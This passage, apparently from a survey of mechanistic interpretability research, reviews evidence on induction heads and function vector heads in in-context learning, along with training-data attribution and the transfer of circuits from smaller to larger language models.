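The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map, it did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from its training data. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a practical safeguard, and a stricter one than testing on new sentences with familiar names.

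Restricting the map to simple functions also helps, and Sutter and colleagues recommend it when there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can still join unrelated features into a false pathway, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations alone, however, were too limited to find meaningful variables in some harder tasks.

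A third safeguard is to check how strong an explanation's claim is. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. The hypothesis that a layer contains the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, even the early ones, where other tests showed that the three numbers were still separate. Because the swapped subspace was large enough to carry all the inputs, later layers could still do the addition, so a perfect score was little evidence that a layer already contained the sum.

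In the middle layers, hypotheses such as "the first two numbers are already added" held for only some inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several algorithms and chose which one to apply based on the input. Some competing explanations may each describe part of a model that works in more than one way. The method can also leave an input unexplained, which raises accuracy but weakens the overall claim.

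Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not settle which explanation of their networks was right, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's states, including those of the parts it leaves out. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) instead tries to change the units of analysis. It describes a transformer's computation through the eigenvalues of a matrix, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and proves that researchers can recover them from finite data. That would make the units unique, but researchers would still have to work out what they mean.

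Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For some purposes, a explanation that isn't unique is enough. Gao and colleagues could predict a model's mistakes on long lists because they knew it averages over brackets, even if other descriptions also fit. But predicting and controlling a model is not enough to show that a behaviour depends on certain heads and no others, or to decide between the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

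## In-context learning: how ablation results change with model size

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model continues with "slow". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Their ablations supported this in small models. Later ablations in larger models suggest that a different kind of attention head is mainly responsible for learning from examples of a task in the prompt, while induction heads matter more for predicting ordinary text.

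### The case from 2022

In-context learning has two common measures. Few-shot accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right after a few worked examples. The other measure compares the model's loss at different points in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues chose the second because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A model that uses its context well has a lower loss at token 500 than at token 50, so its score is negative. A score of −0.4 nats means that the model's probability for the correct token is, as a geometric mean, about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

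"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, from a single layer without MLPs to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never made this jump.

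Something else could have caused both changes. A model might learn at that point to combine heads from different layers, for example, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. So the researchers changed the architecture. Normally an earlier layer has to supply the previous-token information that induction heads need. In the changed models, each head could instead mix the previous token's key into the current one:

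k′(j) = s k(j) + (1 − s) k(j−1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. If s is 0, then in "cat sat … cat" the position of "sat" carries the key for "cat", and the second "cat" can attend to that position without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, the jump appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer models. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the jump in small models. Other mechanisms could still contribute in a large model.

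The strongest evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning came from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but there heads and MLPs can produce it together, which makes the size of an ablation effect harder to interpret.

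Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied on the timing of the jump, the resemblance to smaller models and some striking examples. One head in the 40-layer model met the definition of an induction head and also attended to matching words across English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Induction heads can evidently do more than copy literally, but we can't tell from a few examples how much of the model's performance depends on them.

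They graded their own evidence for a weaker and a stronger claim:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Oddly, they also found that after the jump, the measured improvement was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Large models predict text better throughout, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Their measure starts at token 50, so it misses most of that advantage.

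### Heads that carry the task

Two other groups found that some attention heads represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite". A function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs over many prompts for one task. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

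To score a head, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: slow, fast: cold, up:". The examples no longer show what the task is. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task:

function vector score = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of "down" from 0.05 to 0.20 (invented figures), the score is 0.15. This method is activation patching in the denoising direction, except that it inserts an average activation instead of a single clean one. Averaging the scores over many tasks favours heads that carry task information across tasks.

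Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads by function vector score with the top 2 per cent by induction score, which measures attention on repeated random tokens. In seven models, no head was on both lists. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent, but the two scores are still related. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than at least 90 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high by function vector score.

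### Removing one kind of head at a time

They then removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads by mean ablation, starting with those that had the highest function vector scores or the highest induction scores. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and the two effects converged as more heads were removed.

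This could happen simply because the two scores are correlated. The longer the two lists of removed heads are, the more heads they share. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2 per cent by function vector score, and vice versa. In a model with 1,000 heads, this protects the 20 with the highest function vector scores. If 10 of those were among the 50 strongest induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt would skip them and remove the next 10 on the list.

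With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, even with the strongest induction heads left in place. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size. None of the 19 test tasks was used to score the heads, and the main findings held with other replacement values.

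This is strong evidence that larger models hardly need their pure induction heads for few-shot tasks, but it is less clear what they do need. The function vector score selects heads for their effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score selects them for an attention pattern on random tokens. We should therefore expect heads with high function vector scores to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even when the test uses different tasks. Ablation with exclusion also never removes the heads that rank highly on both scores, and these may use pattern matching to work out the task.

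*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected function vector heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they respond to the answers given in the examples, and found that some help produce the correct answer while others work against it. Ablating the whole group therefore measures only their net effect.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how each ablation changed the improvement in loss between tokens 50 and 500. On this measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with model size. They consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusions differ from those of Olsson and colleagues in 2022. It isn't the only reason, because in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models neither kind of head affected this measure much more than random heads did, whereas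 Olsson and colleagues found clear effects in small models. However, Olsson and colleagues excluded no induction heads from ablation, and some of their models had no MLPs.

Copying probably explains much of the difference between the measures. Many tokens in ordinary text complete a word pair that has already occurred, and a model has more chances to copy them at token 500 than at token 50.

Şahin and colleagues trained a model without the loss on such tokens, and by the loss measure it seemed to get worse at in-context learning as training went on. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers rather than copied ones, it scored 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for a normally trained model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. With examples containing the right answer removed, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the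 normal one only 15.1, so part of the normal model's few-shot accuracy had come from copying.

They also recalculated the loss measure using only tokens that copying can't predict. The sudden jump then disappeared from the normal model too, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. So the jump that Olsson and colleagues observed was probably, in large part, the model learning to copy.

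The loss measure can also mislead because it is the difference between a model's loss early in a text and its loss later on. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer with 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating layers during training. The third, a looped model, ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass. The looped model's loss fell more over the course of a text than the ordinary model's, partly because its early predictions were worse, but its loss was still higher at the end.

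These models also show that size alone doesn't determine which heads matter. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot performance and raised the loss on late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model came from heads that were already induction heads when the model was shallow and were copied when its layers were duplicated. Function vector heads also remained important. Yin and Steinhardt's result may therefore depend on the usual way of training as well as on the number of parameters.

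### Do induction heads turn into function vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

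Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. This fits the timing of few-shot accuracy, which began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did. Another possibility is that a head performs both functions all along, and its induction score falls because it attends to more varied things. They think this is less likely, because removing function vector heads that lack a high induction score still seriously harms few-shot accuracy.

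They proposed suppressing induction heads during training as a further test, and Şahin and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Their altered model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but function vector heads still formed and still mattered for few-shot tasks. Function vector heads therefore don't need induction heads of normal strength in order to form. However, the altered model could still copy to some extent, with accuracy on repeated random tokens 66 per cent lower than the normal model's, so its weaker induction heads may have been enough.

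### Adding and removing the data behind induction heads

Researchers can also test the link by changing how many examples of copying a model sees in training. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, with and without added copying exercises. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string again. At the start of training, half of the texts had an exercise before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Both versions of each model trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

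In the two smaller models, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, but few-shot accuracy didn't consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better than the one also trained on the exercises on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. It also had stronger induction heads, the mechanism the exercises were meant to strengthen.

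Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction heads in every layer, or the same number of random heads. These are the relative changes in accuracy on the 19 tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text only: induction heads removed | Natural text only: random heads removed | With copying exercises: induction heads removed | With copying exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
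| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the models trained only on natural text more than the models also trained on the exercises. Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises create redundant induction heads that the model doesn't depend on.

The random ablations make this less certain. Removing random heads raised one model's accuracy by 17 per cent, so the measurements are noisy. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones is larger for the model trained with exercises, at 14.1 points against 10.4. The few-shot scores are better evidence for the broader point that stronger induction behaviour doesn't necessarily make a model better at learning from examples.

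The 19.5 per cent drop in the largest model seems to conflict with the finding that induction heads hardly matter above a billion parameters. But Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function vector heads from ablation, so they may have removed heads that act as both types. Yin and Steinhardt also saw a larger effect before they excluded function vector heads.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, started from natural text and looked for the examples that produce induction heads. They estimated the influence of each training example z on a head's score f:

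influence = −(gradient of the loss on z)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of f)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the calculation uses only the head's own weights. Suppose the head had a single weight, with a loss gradient of −1, H equal to 2 and a score gradient of 0.4. The influence would be 1 × ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. Training on the example increases the weight, which raises the head's score, so counting the example more heavily in training should strengthen the head.

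Influence scores are only estimates, so researchers tested them by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when induction heads form. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most a tenth of the data, delayed the formation of induction heads, and repeating those examples sped it up. Leaving out or repeating randomly chosen examples had little effect. The influential examples were mostly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters.

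These examples affect how soon induction heads form more than whether they form. The altered models eventually reached similar induction scores, and the heads still strengthened somewhat when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the examples during the critical period. Ordinary text evidently contains enough repetition to produce induction heads.

In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, which Chen and colleagues regard as direct causal evidence of a link. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. This measure mostly reflects copying, which training on repetitive text could improve through mechanisms other than induction heads. Removing data also affects the whole model, not just the chosen heads, and the researchers accept that a hidden common cause is possible. The experiment supports a link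 between repetitive data, induction heads and later-token loss in small models, but doesn't establish whether that link extends to few-shot learning.

### Carrying a circuit over to a larger model

The influential data carried over between model sizes. Chen and colleagues generated artificial text from the patterns they had found with the 14-million-parameter model and added it to the training data of the 160-million-parameter model. This raised the larger model's induction score by 9.8 per cent, while text based on the larger model's own influential examples raised it by 2.6 per cent.

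Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, asked whether a circuit found in a small model can also help to locate one in a larger model. They began with a list s of importance scores for the small model's heads and MLPs. A learned matrix W turns these into scores for the larger model's parts, and a sigmoid function turns each of those into a number m between 0 and 1:

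m = sigmoid(sW)

If the small model has two parts with scores 0.9 and 0.1, and W has rows (2, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), the larger model's three parts get scores of 1.8, 0.1 and −0.9. The sigmoid turns these into m values of 0.86, 0.52 and 0.29. Each part's activation is a mixture, with a share m from a normal prompt and the rest from a corrupted one. Training adjusts W to keep the larger model's output close to normal while keeping the values of m low.

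They evaluated the results by faithfulness, averaged over circuits of every size. (It can exceed 1 if a circuit does better than the whole model.) These are the scores for simple multiple-choice questions:

| Small model → larger model | Untrained random mapping | Best trained mapping | Circuit found directly in the larger model | Share of the gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
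| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The last column gives the ratio of the other two scores after subtracting the random score from each. Shao and colleagues divide the raw scores, which gives 28 to 33 per cent for Qwen, even though Qwen's mapped circuits are only slightly better than random ones.

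Transfer works best from the 1-billion-parameter to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A mapping trained on five tasks and tested on the sixth scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. Shao and colleagues suggest that importance scores are more reliable in small models. The direct method also did poorly in the 3-billion model, which made it easier to match.

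To check that the small model's circuit was contributing, the researchers shuffled its scores among its parts. The result on the multiple-choice questions fell almost to chance, but on a set of easy science questions it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40. Much of the science result must therefore have come from the mapping itself, which they had trained by intervening on the larger model.

Even the best transfers only predict which heads and MLPs matter. They don't show that matching parts do the same thing in both models.

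### Which part of a finding generalises

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes asking in what respect two models share a mechanism. Their heads may do the same thing, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same components, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A finding can carry over in only some of these respects.

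Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia with 14 to 410 million parameters and nine random seeds for each. The timing of their formation was very consistent. They appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve over training time explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention across all the models. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and became stronger. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, so a claim about a particular layer might fail in a model that differs only in its seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

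Induction heads do well on most of these criteria. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and they work together with previous-token heads. But Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that their importance for few-shot accuracy changes with model size, so finding the same kind of head in a larger model doesn't establish that it matters as much there. Researchers have to repeat the ablation there, with the same measure of in-context learning, to find out.
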